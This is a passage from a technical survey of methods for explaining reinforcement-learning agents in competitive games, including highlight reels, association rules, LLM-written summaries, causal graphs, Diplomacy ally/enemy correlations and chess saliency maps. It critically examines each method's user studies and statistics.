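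Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three Pac-Man agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Participants watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the scores hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned 10 cents whenever they picked the better agent. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. The opening clips were particularly misleading about the best agent, possibly because it took more risks early on. In a second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped participants tell the two weaker agents apart but made no significant difference to the easier comparisons.

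These results show that people can use highlights to judge which agent is stronger, but not that they can predict what either agent will do. Two equally strong agents may play in completely different styles. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that earlier user studies focused on how skilled the agents seemed.

A highlights reel also can't show how common a behaviour is, because the program selects unusual moments. If all five clips show Pac-Man chasing ghosts, viewers may think the agent does little else. Amir and Amir recommend that summaries convey how likely each situation is. For example, a caption could read "A similar situation came up in 120 of 1,000 matches, and the agent attacked in 84 of them."

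### How the importance score misleads in a contest

The table shows three positions that could come up in a competitive game, with the agent's Q-value for each legal move.

| Position | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Best minus worst | Best minus second best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two good moves and a blunder | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.9 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| One good move | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Two equally good moves | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

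HIGHLIGHTS can choose a position because one available move is a blunder, even if any competent player would avoid that move and the choice among the others hardly matters. Amir and Amir acknowledge that the score may not make sense in games with many actions, because an agent never considers the worst one. In most competitive games, at least one move on almost every turn would lose the match. The Q-value of a terrible move may also be inaccurate, since the agent has rarely tried it. The score must also exclude illegal moves, because a meaningless value for one of them could determine the result.

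*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) raises a similar objection. In a small Pac-Man game, the score selected positions right beside the food, where eating is much better than turning away but a player would hardly need guidance.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) selects positions by the gap between the best and second-best Q-values, which would pick the position with one good move. Its Pac-Man agents received four types of reward, including 1 point for a normal pill and 20 to 160 for a ghost. The agent with no special weighting concentrated on normal pills, although each was worth the least. An observer who had read only the list of rewards would probably have expected it to chase ghosts.

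Neither score would select a position with two equally good moves, but such positions matter most in a game with a mixed equilibrium. In the earlier game between Row and Column, both of Row's moves were worth 0.2, so Row's only decision would score zero, even though Row's entire strategy is how often it plays each move.

*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists other selection criteria that could help: how often the agent visits a state, how confident or indecisive it is there, and whether the state is better or worse than those around it. The paper suggests that indecision could reveal an agent's limitations. In a contest, though, an agent that divides its choices evenly between moves may be playing perfectly. A clip of one such decision would show only one move, so observers would learn more from a count of how often the agent chose each.

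### Mining rules from Street Fighter matches

A program can search thousands of recorded matches for situations in which an agent often takes a particular action. In *Explaining the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents using Association Rules*, Parham, de Lille and Cappart did this for three Q-learning agents that played Street Fighter II Turbo, a game in which two fighters have 99 seconds to empty each other's health bar.

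All three agents received 1 for winning and −3 for losing. The balanced agent also gained reward for damaging its opponent and lost reward for taking damage. Of these two damage terms, the defensive agent had only the penalty and the aggressive agent had only the reward. The text makes the intended signs clear, but the printed formula reverses them because it multiplies a positive weight by the change in the opponent's health, which is negative after a hit.

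The researchers read each fighter's position, health and movements from the game's memory. They sorted the numbers into categories, such as close, middle or far for the distance between the fighters, and recorded which of 21 actions the agent chose. Each agent played 10,000 games, which produced roughly 100,000 records.

An association rule has the form "if these conditions hold, the agent tends to take this action". Suppose that in 100,000 records, the opponent is close and in the air 4,000 times. The agent throws a low punch on 1,200 of those occasions and 6,000 times overall. Three numbers describe the rule:

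- Support is the share of all records that contain both the situation and the action: 1,200/100,000 = 1.2%.
- Confidence is how often the agent takes the action in that situation: 1,200/4,000 = 30%. It has nothing to do with the confidence calculated from Q-values.
- Lift is the confidence divided by the action's overall frequency: 30%/6% = 5. The agent throws this punch five times as often in this situation as it does on average.

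Parham and colleagues kept rules with at least 1% support and 1% confidence, then ranked them by lift. The paper's lift formula leaves out the total number of records and would give 0.00005 here, but the published results are far too large to have come from it.

The balanced agent's top rule was to jump forward when the opponent was moving, at middle distance and on its right (lift 9.34). The researchers interpret this as jumping over the opponent to land behind it, a common tactic in the game. The other two agents' top five rules were all about the same five actions:

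| Action | Lift for the defensive agent | Lift for the aggressive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hard punch while crouching | 31.1 | 39.67 |
| Walking backward | 19.27 | 19.28 |
| Light punch while crouching | 16.0 | 20.29 |
| Crouching down | 7.03 | 3.96 |
| Jumping kick | 5.73 | 12.3 |

Parham and colleagues take the higher lifts for the light punch and jumping kick as signs that the aggressive agent is more aggressive, but lift doesn't measure how often an agent attacks. If one agent uses a kick for 2% of its moves overall and 20% in a certain situation, the lift is 10. If another uses it for 20% overall and 60% in that situation, the lift is only 3, although the second agent kicks far more. Counting attacks per match would compare the two styles better.

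Ranking by lift also favours rare actions. Since confidence can't exceed 100%, a lift of 39.67 means the hard punch makes up at most 2.5% of the aggressive agent's moves. The 1% minimum support means it makes up at least 1%, so the rule's confidence is at least about 40%. The paper gives only the lift of each rule, so readers can't tell whether the agent throws the punch in two out of five such situations or in all of them.

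### Why a correlation is not a reason

The rule for walking backward applies when both fighters have high health and are at middle distance, and the agent is standing still. This may just describe the start of a round, when health is high because nobody has landed a hit yet. If so, the agent might step back just as readily with low health. The researchers had removed the clock from the data, so no rule could include the time.

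Another rule is that the agent crouches down when it is already crouching. This may show only that it tends to continue what it is doing.

An analyst with a copy of the agent could test whether health matters by changing it from high to low and keeping everything else the same. If the agent still walks backward, high health is not the reason. A causal graph of the game can help the analyst decide which conditions to change, because it shows which events influence others.

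The number of possible rules is a further problem. The categories allow about 1.26 million combinations of conditions, which with 21 actions gives more than 26 million possible rules. Most would fall below the minimum support, but with so many candidates, the highest lift is probably partly due to chance. Parham and colleagues did not test their rules on further matches, so the rules are best treated as possible habits to investigate.

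### Compressing matches into sequences of moves

A rule about one action can miss a plan that takes many steps. Suppose an agent's moves in one match are east, east, north, north, attack, attack, and in another they are east, north, north, north, attack, attack. Removing consecutive repeats turns both into "east, north, attack", so an analyst can group them under the same approach.

Wai, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, use a more flexible version of this idea. They studied teams of four learned agents, each controlling a tank in StarCraft II, against enemies controlled by the game's built-in AI. Their program stores the teams' actions in a memory network that groups similar events and matches. A setting called vigilance controls this grouping. In networks of this type, the higher the vigilance, the more similar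 sequences must be for the network to merge them. The program then divides each match into time intervals, picks out the significant events and removes repeats.

In one scenario, the tanks had to defeat the enemy and reach a target via eight points on the map. The researchers condensed a winning match of 254 steps into 60 intervals and printed them as 26 lines of coded moves. In steps 57 to 76, the tanks attack enemy 1, then enemies 2, 0 and 3. A commentator might call this "destroying the enemies one at a time", but the program doesn't generate that name. People who name a sequence may also add a purpose that the moves don't show.

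Compression can remove details that an opponent needs to know. A two-step feint might disappear when each interval covers about four steps. The order of attacks could also depend on where the enemies happened to stand, so an analyst would have to check whether the same order recurs in other matches and against other opponents before calling it a strategy.

In the user study, people with varying experience of strategy games watched videos with and without explanations, then rated the explanations' clarity and usefulness and their own satisfaction from 1 to 5. Wai and colleagues report overall agreement of 86.67% for a simpler battle and 83.33% for the scenario with eight points, but the paper doesn't give the number of participants. The ratings show that people liked the explanations. Participants didn't have to predict what the tanks would do, so the study doesn't show whether the explanations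 taught them the agents' habits.

### Summaries written by language models

A language model can summarise many matches in a few plain paragraphs. In Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir's *SySLLM* (2025), a captioning program describes each step, including which objects the agent can see and which action it takes. The language model receives these descriptions for 50 runs of the task, along with the rewards collected so far, an explanation of the task and instructions for writing the summary. It receives no Q-values and has no access to the agent's network.

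The same prompt can produce different summaries, so the program generates ten and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then chooses the summary whose list is fifth closest to the average. The researchers found that summaries near the average tended to be general, while those further away contained more detail about particular situations.

In *From Actions to Words*, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) extended the method to longer tasks. If the record is too long for the model, the program summarises it in parts and then summarises the summaries. The researchers tested the method on agents in simple grid worlds and in Crafter, a survival game inspired by Minecraft. None of these tasks was a contest between learning agents. For competitive games, the model would also need information about who the opponent was, what each player could see and which moves were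 legal.

Six graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning checked the model's summaries for invented habits and omissions. For each agent, they watched a two-minute video and wrote their own summary, then judged the points in the model's summary that they had not mentioned. Each of the model's points scored 1 for a match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 if it was unsupported. On average across eight agents, the model's summaries covered 84% of the students' points, and the model's points scored 0.839.

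That score is 16% short of full credit, which could mean that about one claim in six was completely unsupported, that about one in three was partly wrong, or some mix of the two. In one grid world, the model wrote that the agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles", and every expert who judged the claim rejected it.

The true error rate could be higher or lower, because two minutes of video may not show a rare habit and the experts did not check each claim against the full logs. They gave the highest of the eight scores, 0.929, to a flawed summary of a Crafter agent that chose every action at random. The summary describes "consistent, ineffective patterns of action" and attributes them to limits in the agent's decision-making. It also says the agent often did nothing, although an agent that picks uniformly at random should choose this no more often than any other action.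 In a grid world, however, the model correctly reported that a random agent had no clear strategy.

Admoni and colleagues also compare some claims with performance figures. For the claim that one agent turns towards the nearest key or door, they cite the agent's 93% success rate and short runs. But an agent could succeed just as often by walking along the walls. The direct test is to count how often the agent turns towards the nearest key or door, over every step at which one is in view.

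In a study with 192 people, 75.5% preferred the written summaries to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos. Some said that the text explained why the agent acted as it did, but the model that wrote the summaries was given only descriptions, actions and rewards, so any reasons in the text were guesses. When participants had to match a summary to one of three agents, the text and video groups did about equally well. For the agent with a very narrow field of view, the text group was significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate.

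Admoni (2026) writes in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* that as written summaries of an agent's behaviour become more abstract and fluent, it becomes harder to tell whether they reflect what the agent does. Both versions of SySLLM used GPT-4 Turbo, and newer models may make fewer mistakes, but a developer could still check for invented habits by giving the model logs from an agent that acts at random and counting how many habits it reports.

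### Checking a claimed tendency

The same test works for a habit suggested by a video, a rule, a sequence or a language model. The analyst first turns the claim into something they can count. For example, "the agent is aggressive" could become "when an enemy unit is within two squares and the agent can either attack or retreat, it attacks about 80% of the time". Requiring that the agent can do either excludes forced moves.

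The analyst then has to test the habit on matches that were not used to find it. With 1,000 recorded matches, 700 could be used to look for habits and 300 kept for testing them. Each match should go entirely into one group, because neighbouring turns of the same match are often nearly identical. The analyst also has to settle the wording of the claim before anyone looks at the test matches. If the analyst changes "two squares" to "three squares" after seeing the results, the new claim has to be tested on new matches.

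Some of the test matches should be against opponents that the agent didn't face in the first set. Suppose the results for the claim about attacking are as follows:

| Opponent in the test matches | Times the situation arose | Agent attacked | Claim failed | Attack rate in other situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same opponents as before | 200 | 156 (78%) | 22% | 40% |
| An earlier version of the agent | 150 | 111 (74%) | 26% | 38% |
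| A new, very aggressive opponent | 120 | 54 (45%) | 55% | 43% |

Overall, the agent attacked on 321 of 470 occasions, or 68%. This percentage doesn't show that the habit almost disappears against the aggressive opponent, where a nearby enemy makes the agent hardly more likely to attack. It would also change if the analyst included more matches against that opponent. It would be more accurate to report that the agent usually attacks nearby enemies when facing opponents like those in its earlier matches, but not when facing a very aggressive one.

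A correct claim about an agent that randomises can still fail on some turns. Row should play B 60% of the time, so "Row usually plays B" will fail on about 40% of turns even if Row follows its strategy perfectly. The analyst should instead check whether the predicted percentage holds across the new matches. If the log includes the agent's action probabilities, comparing the prediction with those removes some of the luck.

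If a claim about the agent holds on all 30 occasions in the test matches, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, even if the occasions are independent. Thirty occasions from two matches are much weaker evidence than thirty from thirty different matches, so a report should give the number of occasions and the number of matches. It should also name the version of the agent.

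## Showing how the agent responds to its opponents

The agent in the last example attacked nearby enemies 78% of the time against familiar opponents, but only 45% against a very aggressive one. It may have noticed the aggression and become more careful. But aggressive opponents also create different positions, perhaps with more enemy units close by, and the agent might make the same choices in those positions against anyone. Match records can't easily separate these explanations, because the opponent and the positions change together. An analyst with a copy of the agent can change one while keeping the other the same.

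### Replaying a position with one thing changed

In the simplest test, the analyst loads a saved position, lets the agent play on against several opponents, and compares the agent's actions. The analyst should run many continuations against each opponent with different random seeds, so that chance variation isn't mistaken for a response to the opponent.

If the agent's policy takes only the current state as input, it will choose its first move after loading with the same probabilities against every opponent. Differences can appear only later, once the opponents' moves have led to different states. The test can therefore show that the agent builds more defences against one opponent than another, but that difference alone doesn't show that the agent can tell them apart.

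The analyst can also keep the same opponent and change one fact about its forces. The table gives invented results for an agent deciding whether to attack an enemy unit.

| Change to the position | Probability of attacking |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| The enemy unit is almost destroyed | 90% |
| A second enemy unit stands behind it | 35% |
| A second enemy unit stands where the agent can't see it | 70% |

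The last row is a control. The agent can't observe the hidden unit, so the probability of its choice should stay the same. If it changed, the edit must have altered something else in the agent's input.

Edited positions have to be possible under the rules. If an analyst adds an enemy unit without removing the resources needed to build it, the agent may face a combination it never met in training, and its reaction may reveal little about how it normally plays.

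### Adapting during a match

To test whether an agent adapts to its opponent, the analyst has to keep the position the same and change the turns that led to it. An agent can adapt only if it remembers earlier turns, receives them as part of its input, or keeps learning while it plays.

In the game between Row and Column, suppose Column has played Left in 15 of the last 20 rounds. If Column continues at this rate, A is worth 1.25 to Row and B is worth −0.5. A Row player with a fixed equilibrium policy will still choose A 40% of the time, while one that adapts will choose it more often. If the analyst replaces the record with one in which Column played Left only 5 times, only the adaptive player will shift towards B.

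Hidden information complicates this test, because the opponent's earlier moves are also evidence about what it holds now. A poker agent that folds after a series of raises may be responding to the cards the opponent is likely to hold in this hand, without having learned anything about the opponent's habits. The analyst could instead change the record of previous hands, whose cards no longer matter, and keep the current hand the same.

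An agent with a fixed policy may do well only because the policy suits the opponents it has met. *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots* (2025) describes simulated fighter pilots that learned partly through self-play. A "commander" policy chooses which of several control policies a pilot should use. With the commander, the agents won 80% of ten-against-ten battles with enemies that used three control policies in fixed proportions of 40%, 40% and 20%.

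This figure could change a great deal with the enemy's behaviour. Suppose an agent wins 95% of its matches against one type of enemy, 85% against a second and 40% against a third. If the three types appear in the proportions above, it wins 80% overall. If the proportions change to 20%, 20% and 60%, it wins only 60%, although it plays the same way.

In *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics*, Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues (2025) review methods for explaining reinforcement learning agents and adapt several to different air-combat scenarios. They want to connect the agents' tactics with reasoning that people can follow, and they see uses in planning and in training military personnel. A trainee who learns a tactic from an agent needs to know which opponents the tactic worked against.

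A commander policy's decisions are easier to explain than individual control movements. The flight simulator used for the simulated pilots updates 100 times a second, so an account of every small movement would be unreadable. An analyst could instead report when the commander switched from one control policy to another, then move an enemy aircraft and check whether the switch still happens.

### A causal graph drawn by hand

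A causal graph, whose arrows show what influences what, can help answer many questions at once, whereas editing positions answers them one at a time. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, built a causal graph for an agent that played a simplified version of StarCraft II with four actions and nine variables. They call it an action influence model because every arrow belongs to one of the agent's actions. The table shows the main part of the model.

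| Action | What its effect depends on | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Build a supply depot | Workers | Supply depots |
| Build barracks | Workers | Barracks |
| Train units | Supply depots and barracks | Size of the army |
| Attack | Size of the army | Enemy units and buildings destroyed |

The researchers drew the arrows themselves, and the program learned the size of each effect. During training, it stored the state before and after every action and fitted a regression for each variable that the action could change. When the agent built a supply depot, for example, the program updated only the regression for supply depots.

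To answer "Why did you build a supply depot?", the program follows the arrows from that action to the end of the graph. The chain runs from depots to the army and then to destroyed units and buildings. In a longer chain, the program would keep only the first variable affected, the final ones, and those just before the end.

For a "why not" question, the program also follows the chain for the action the agent rejected and estimates the variables' ideal values. It then reports the differences. In the paper's example, the agent has one supply depot and two barracks, and somebody asks why it didn't build more barracks. The model's estimate of the ideal number of depots is three. The program answers that building supply depots is more desirable because the agent needs more of them, and that the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

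The goal in this answer comes from the graph. Madumal and colleagues define the reward variables as those with no arrows leading out of them, so whoever draws the graph largely decides which goals the answer attributes to the agent. The same graph would produce the same answer for an agent rewarded only for winning.

The example also represents the opponent only by counts of what the agent has already destroyed, so the explanation would be the same whether the opponent was preparing an attack or had hardly any army. Showing how the agent responds to a threat would require variables for the opposing forces it has seen, with arrows from those variables to the agent's choices.

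Madumal and colleagues checked the model by using it to predict the agent's next action. They assumed that the agent would choose the action with the biggest effect on its variables. The best version was right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II and between 57% and 86% in five simpler tasks. They don't compare these figures with the accuracy of always guessing the most common action, which might also be high if the agent takes one action most of the time.

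### Testing the hand-made graph on people

Madumal and colleagues then divided 120 people into four equal groups and showed them clips of the agent playing against the game's built-in AI. Three of the groups could ask why the agent had or hadn't taken an action, and received a written answer with a diagram. One of these groups got explanations from the causal graph, another got a more detailed version, and the third was told only which variables an action was likely to increase.

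Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct answer earned two points and "I don't know" earned one. The last column below uses a second scoring that counted only correct answers.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 | Correct predictions out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graph | 10.90 | 5.5 |
| Detailed causal graph | 10.20 | 5.1 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 | 4.5 |
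| None | 8.53 | 4.2 |

The group with the simpler causal graph did significantly better than the group with no explanation (p = 0.006) and the group with relevant variables (p = 0.034). The graph improved prediction, which reward bars didn't consistently do in the tank experiment, but only by about one more correct answer in eight. A person who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, almost as much as the average person without explanations.

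The detailed graph, which included more of the causal chain, didn't produce a significant improvement over either of the other conditions. People with the simpler graph rated their explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the relevant-variable explanations, but they didn't feel they understood the agent significantly better. The explanations also had no significant effect on trust. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction with the agent first, or that the agent was not a trustworthy StarCraft player.

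All the clips came from one 22-minute recording of the agent against the built-in AI. The participants learned to predict the agent against that opponent, so the experiment can't show whether their understanding would carry over to other opponents.

Saulières identifies the hand-made graph as the method's main shortcoming. The follow-up paper, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), still used a hand-made graph but added a decision tree to represent the agent's policy. Later researchers have tried to learn the graph's arrows from data.

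### Learning the graph from recorded matches

In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) look for relationships between the numbers of units on each side instead of attaching arrows to actions. They argue that such arrows work badly in games where each player controls many units, because the rules already determine what each unit can do. Spectators would learn nothing new from an arrow showing that attacking units destroy the enemy base.

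They tested this in MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which two players gather resources, build units and try to eliminate each other. Both players can see the entire 16 × 16 map. The agent plays blue and its opponent plays red. Workers gather resources and build barracks, which produce light, heavy and ranged fighting units. Light and heavy units must be next to their target to attack, while ranged units can hit from up to three squares away. Heavy units do four points of damage per attack and can take four, while ranged units do one and die after taking one.

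The program builds its graph as follows:

1. It replays the agent's matches and converts each state into counts, such as two blue workers and one red heavy unit. Experts on the game chose these variables. The program stores a new record only when something has changed.
2. For every pair of variables, it trains a model to predict the next change in one from the current value of the other, while taking the remaining variables into account. The model adds together the predictions of many small regression trees, each of which divides the records into groups and predicts a number for each group.
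3. It asks the model how the prediction would differ if the first variable were higher and everything else stayed the same. By default, it compares an average value with one that is a standard deviation above average. This produces many estimates of the effect.
4. It ignores the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of these estimates. If the rest are all positive or all negative, it draws an arrow.

If the middle 95% of the estimates for the effect of red heavy units on blue workers runs from −0.9 to −0.2, the program draws a negative arrow. If it runs from −0.6 to 0.1, the program draws no arrow because the range includes zero. This rule helps prevent false arrows, but it can miss a response that depends on the situation. For example, an agent might respond to heavy units by building more workers early in a match and fewer later. The range would then include both positive and negative estimates,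 so the program would draw no arrow. Zhang and colleagues suggest grouping similar situations and testing each group separately.

The global graph shows the relationships that hold across the recorded matches. The program can also produce a local graph by applying the trained models to a single position. The local graph shows the direction and size of each effect at that moment, and it can change from turn to turn, so it is more useful to someone watching a match.

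Learning a graph this way is also fast. With 14 variables, the program took an average of 0.5 seconds, compared with 7.4 and 20.9 seconds for two methods based on statistical tests of independence.

### Ranged units against heavy units

In the paper's main example, blue has several workers and is building barracks, while red has finished its barracks and is producing a heavy unit. The local graph has a positive arrow from blue barracks to blue ranged units, and negative arrows from blue ranged units and blue heavy units to red heavy units. Zhang and colleagues interpret the chain from barracks to ranged units to fewer red heavy units as a promising strategy for blue. A few steps later, the agent produced a ranged unit, which destroyed a red heavy unit. When the researchers made the agent build heavy units instead, one of them also destroyed a red heavy unit.

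Blue ranged and heavy units also have negative arrows to each other, with a strength of −0.88 from ranged to heavy and −0.55 from heavy to ranged. The researchers interpret this loop as a trade-off in production, because resources spent on one type aren't available for the other. One of the experts who later tried the system found the loop confusing until the experimenter explained it.

An observer would have to compare the arrows from each blue type to the red heavies to tell which type works better against them. These two strengths don't show this, and neither does one successful attack by each type.

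Readers can also mistake an arrow for a decision by the agent. An arrow from blue ranged units to red heavies mostly describes what happens in combat. An arrow from red heavies to blue workers could mean that the agent builds fewer workers when it faces heavies, or that the heavies kill the workers. To isolate the agent's response, an analyst should use its production orders as the outcome instead of the number of surviving units.

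Missing arrows need as much care. Only barracks can produce heavy units, so red barracks certainly affect the number of red heavies. The arrow from red barracks to red heavies appears in the global graph when the program uses the middle 90% of the estimates, but disappears with the usual 95%. With 99%, the loop between blue ranged and heavy units disappears as well.

### How well the graph predicts the agent's actions

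Zhang and colleagues checked their method by using it to predict what trained agents would do in four environments. These tests used the original state variables and the agents' actions. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| Environment | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
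| PongDuel | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

In MicroRTS-Lite, CausalXRL made wrong predictions 14.0% of the time and the decision tree 19.7%. The causal graph may not explain this improvement, because CausalXRL combines many trees, and such combinations often predict better than a single tree even without a graph. A comparison with the same type of model using all the variables would show how much the graph contributes. The researchers also tested only situations in which the graph contained a cause for the action, so the 14.0% error rate may not apply to every decision.

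Even perfect predictions wouldn't reveal how the agent reaches its decisions. CausalXRL is a surrogate model, a simpler model fitted to the agent's behaviour that people study in place of the agent. Zhang and colleagues state that their graphs describe the policy's behaviour and are not meant to recover its internal reasoning. In MicroRTS, the agent's network receives 27 features for each square of the map. It may never compute the number of red heavy units, even if that number predicts the agent's next move well.

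### Looking for a missing cause

The arrows can be read as causes only if the data include every important confounder, meaning a variable that affects both ends of an arrow. Zhang and colleagues assume that none is missing. They added the time elapsed in the match because two types of unit might both become common at the same stage without affecting each other.

Unit counts leave out other information that could matter, such as where the units are. Suppose an agent builds a ranged unit 60% of the time when the enemy is near its base and 20% of the time otherwise, regardless of which units the enemy has. Suppose also that the enemy is near the base in 80% of positions with several red heavies, but only 20% of positions with few or none.

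| Red heavies | Enemy near the base | Agent builds a ranged unit |
|---|---|---|
| Several | 80% | 52% |
| Few or none | 20% | 28% |

Red heavies have no effect on whether the agent builds ranged units, even though the counts show that it builds them 24 percentage points more often when red heavies are present.

Adding the distance to the enemy as a variable would remove this error, but analysts can't be sure they have thought of every confounder. They can test the arrow directly by editing a position, as in the earlier example with the hidden unit. The analyst replaces a red light unit with a heavy one on the same square and runs a copy of the agent on the new position. If the probability of building a ranged unit stays the same across many such pairs, the arrow was misleading. Zhang and colleagues' interface already lets users change the units on the board, so this check would fit into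 it.

The opponent can also act as a missing variable. In the MicroRTS simulations, red was always COAC, the program that won the game's 2020 AI competition, so any regularity in COAC's play could appear in the graph. If COAC usually attacks soon after producing its second heavy unit, for instance, the agent may seem to respond to the second heavy when it is really responding to the attack. An analyst could build a graph for each of several opponents and keep only the arrows that appear in most of them.

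### Eight experts and the local graph

Zhang and colleagues recruited eight people with more than seven years' experience of strategy games. The experts watched a match, wrote down the relationships they noticed, and compared these with the global graph. They then answered multiple-choice questions about what would happen next, some with the local graph and some without it. They answered eight out of eight correctly with the graph and four out of eight without it.

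The two conditions differed in more than the graph. The experts could look back at earlier states only when they didn't have the graph, and only then did they see SHAP values, which estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. The study therefore compared two sets of tools. Looking back could have helped or distracted the experts, so its effect on the difference in results is unknown.

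Zhang and colleagues warn that the study was too small for a statistically meaningful comparison and was meant only to illustrate trends. The totals suggest that each expert answered one question in each condition. If so, four experts did better with the graph and none did worse. A split that one-sided among four people would happen about one time in eight even if the graph made no difference.

The questions may also have favoured the graph. One asked which type of blue unit would be affected first if the enemy built more heavies, which is close to asking what an arrow in the graph shows. A harder test would ask about the agent's next production order in a position where the graph is wrong. Participants who trusted the graph too much would then do worse than those without it.

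The experts gave the local graphs an average of 4.63 out of 5 for helping them understand the agents and 4.38 for containing enough information. The global graph scored 4.50 and 3.75 on the same measures. One expert said that its arrows didn't show whether having more of one unit led to more or less of another.

### When an opponent can also be a partner

In games with more than two players, an observer also needs to know which opponents the agent is helping and which it is hurting. *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (Orner, Maksimov et al., 2025) presents three explanations for games in which players have some shared and some conflicting interests.

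The first explanation shows how good a move is expected to be for every player. The program simulates the next turn many times with the agent making that move and the others following their own policies, then averages each player's estimated value. The second uses the same kind of simulation to find each opponent's most common reply. For the third, the program lets every player, including the agent, follow its own policy and calculates the correlation between each pair of players' results. A correlation near 1 suggests their interests agree in this position, and one near −1 suggests they conflict.

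Orner and colleagues demonstrate these methods in Diplomacy, a game in which seven European powers compete for territory and submit their moves at the same time. They use the version without negotiation, where players can signal their intentions only through their moves. In one example, Austria attacks Venice and helps Turkey keep Italy out of Constantinople. The correlations show a conflict between Austria and Italy, and the value estimates show that the move is hostile to Italy and friendly to Turkey.

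A positive correlation can arise without cooperation. If Austria and Turkey both border a collapsing Italy, both may gain in the same simulations without helping each other. To find out whether Austria is helping Turkey, an analyst could change only Austria's move and see whether Turkey's expected result changes. The first explanation allows this because it can be calculated for several alternative moves.

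Two human players also marked the friendliest and most hostile powers in 30 positions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the correlations scored 0.74 and 0.81 for identifying enemies, compared with about 0.55 for a random ranking. For friends, they scored 0.66 and 0.78, compared with about 0.57. The correlations match human judgement fairly well, although an agent with an unusual style might have different friends from the ones a human player would expect.

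In the main Diplomacy study, 23 players saw a stronger and a weaker strategy in each of three positions. They rated how willing they were to choose each strategy before and after seeing an explanation.

| Explanation | More willing to choose the stronger strategy | Less willing to choose the weaker strategy | Reported better understanding of the effect on friends and enemies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents' likely moves | 57% | 52% | 23% |
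| Values and correlations | 65% | 43% | 36% |
| All three | 65% | 57% | 41% |

All of these changes were statistically significant except the 23%. The researchers used expected value to decide which strategy was stronger, and two of the three versions showed players those values. Players who saw them could be counted as improving just by choosing the strategy with the higher number, even if they understood nothing else. The players who saw only likely moves did not see these values, so their changes are better evidence that an explanation helped them think about the position. The last column is based on the players' own ratings of their understanding.

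The second study used a game based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which three suspects exchange private messages and then declare each of the others innocent or guilty. The players were language models told to act as a con artist, a selfish but fairly honest politician, or a trusting "simple person". These agents followed written instructions and hadn't learned the game from rewards, but the researchers used them to give a clear example of replacing one opponent.

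With one player of each type, the correlations showed the politician and the simple person cooperating against the con artist. When a second politician replaced the con artist, the correlations showed a balanced mix of cooperation and competition among all three. The politician's instructions were the same in both games, so an observer who had seen only the first game might have wrongly concluded that the politician always allies with the simple person.

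In the study with people, 33 computer science students chose which of two messages a player should send. After seeing the values and correlations, they moved towards the message with the higher expected value in 73% of cases and away from it in 5%. In 30% of cases, they also reported a better understanding of how the messages would affect the other players.

Orner and colleagues left the opponents' likely replies out of this study because their method could be misleading with language models. It made each model choose the most probable word at every step, which sometimes produced results that were unlikely when the models could vary their answers. The same kind of problem can affect a learned agent that randomises. If an opponent has three replies with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, showing only the most likely one will be wrong more often than right. Showing all three with their probabilities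 would avoid this, provided the simulated opponents play like the real ones.

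## Explaining single moves from inside the network

The methods described so far explain an agent using its moves or the values it computes. An analyst with a copy of the agent can also investigate what a single move depended on by altering the input or examining the network's activations, which are the numbers its layers pass to one another. This work can support three different claims, each needing its own test.

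| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The information is present | A simple formula can read it from the activations, but not from the raw input or an untrained network |
| The network uses it | Changing it inside the network changes the move |
| A person can learn it | People choose better in new positions after studying it than similar people who studied something else |

A network can hold information that doesn't affect its choice of move, and it can use information that nobody knows how to teach. Most of the research is on chess, where puzzles have known answers and players already have names for many ideas.

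### Removing one piece at a time

In the tank experiment, some participants saw saliency maps. To make such a map by perturbation, a program alters one part of the input and measures how much the agent's output changes. In chess, it removes each piece in turn, runs the agent on the new position and puts the piece back. The more the output changes, the brighter the piece's square on the map. In an Atari game, the program blurs a small patch of the screen. The method needs only the agent's outputs, so it works even if the analyst can't see inside the network.

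Greydanus and colleagues measured the change in the value of the whole position, or in the probabilities of all the moves. Iyer and colleagues measured the fall in the Q-value of the chosen move. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) argues that these maps often highlight pieces that have nothing to do with the move.

In their main example, the chess engine Stockfish moves a white bishop to b6, where it traps Black's queen and rook. The move works because a white knight protects the bishop, so the map should highlight the knight. Removing White's queen makes every move worse, including the bishop move. Removing a certain black pawn improves a different move but leaves the bishop move as good as before. Neither the queen nor the pawn helps explain why the bishop went to b6.

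Their method, SARFA, scores each piece as follows:

1. It converts the Q-values of all legal moves into shares that add up to 1, using a softmax. Δp is the amount by which the chosen move's share falls when the piece is removed.
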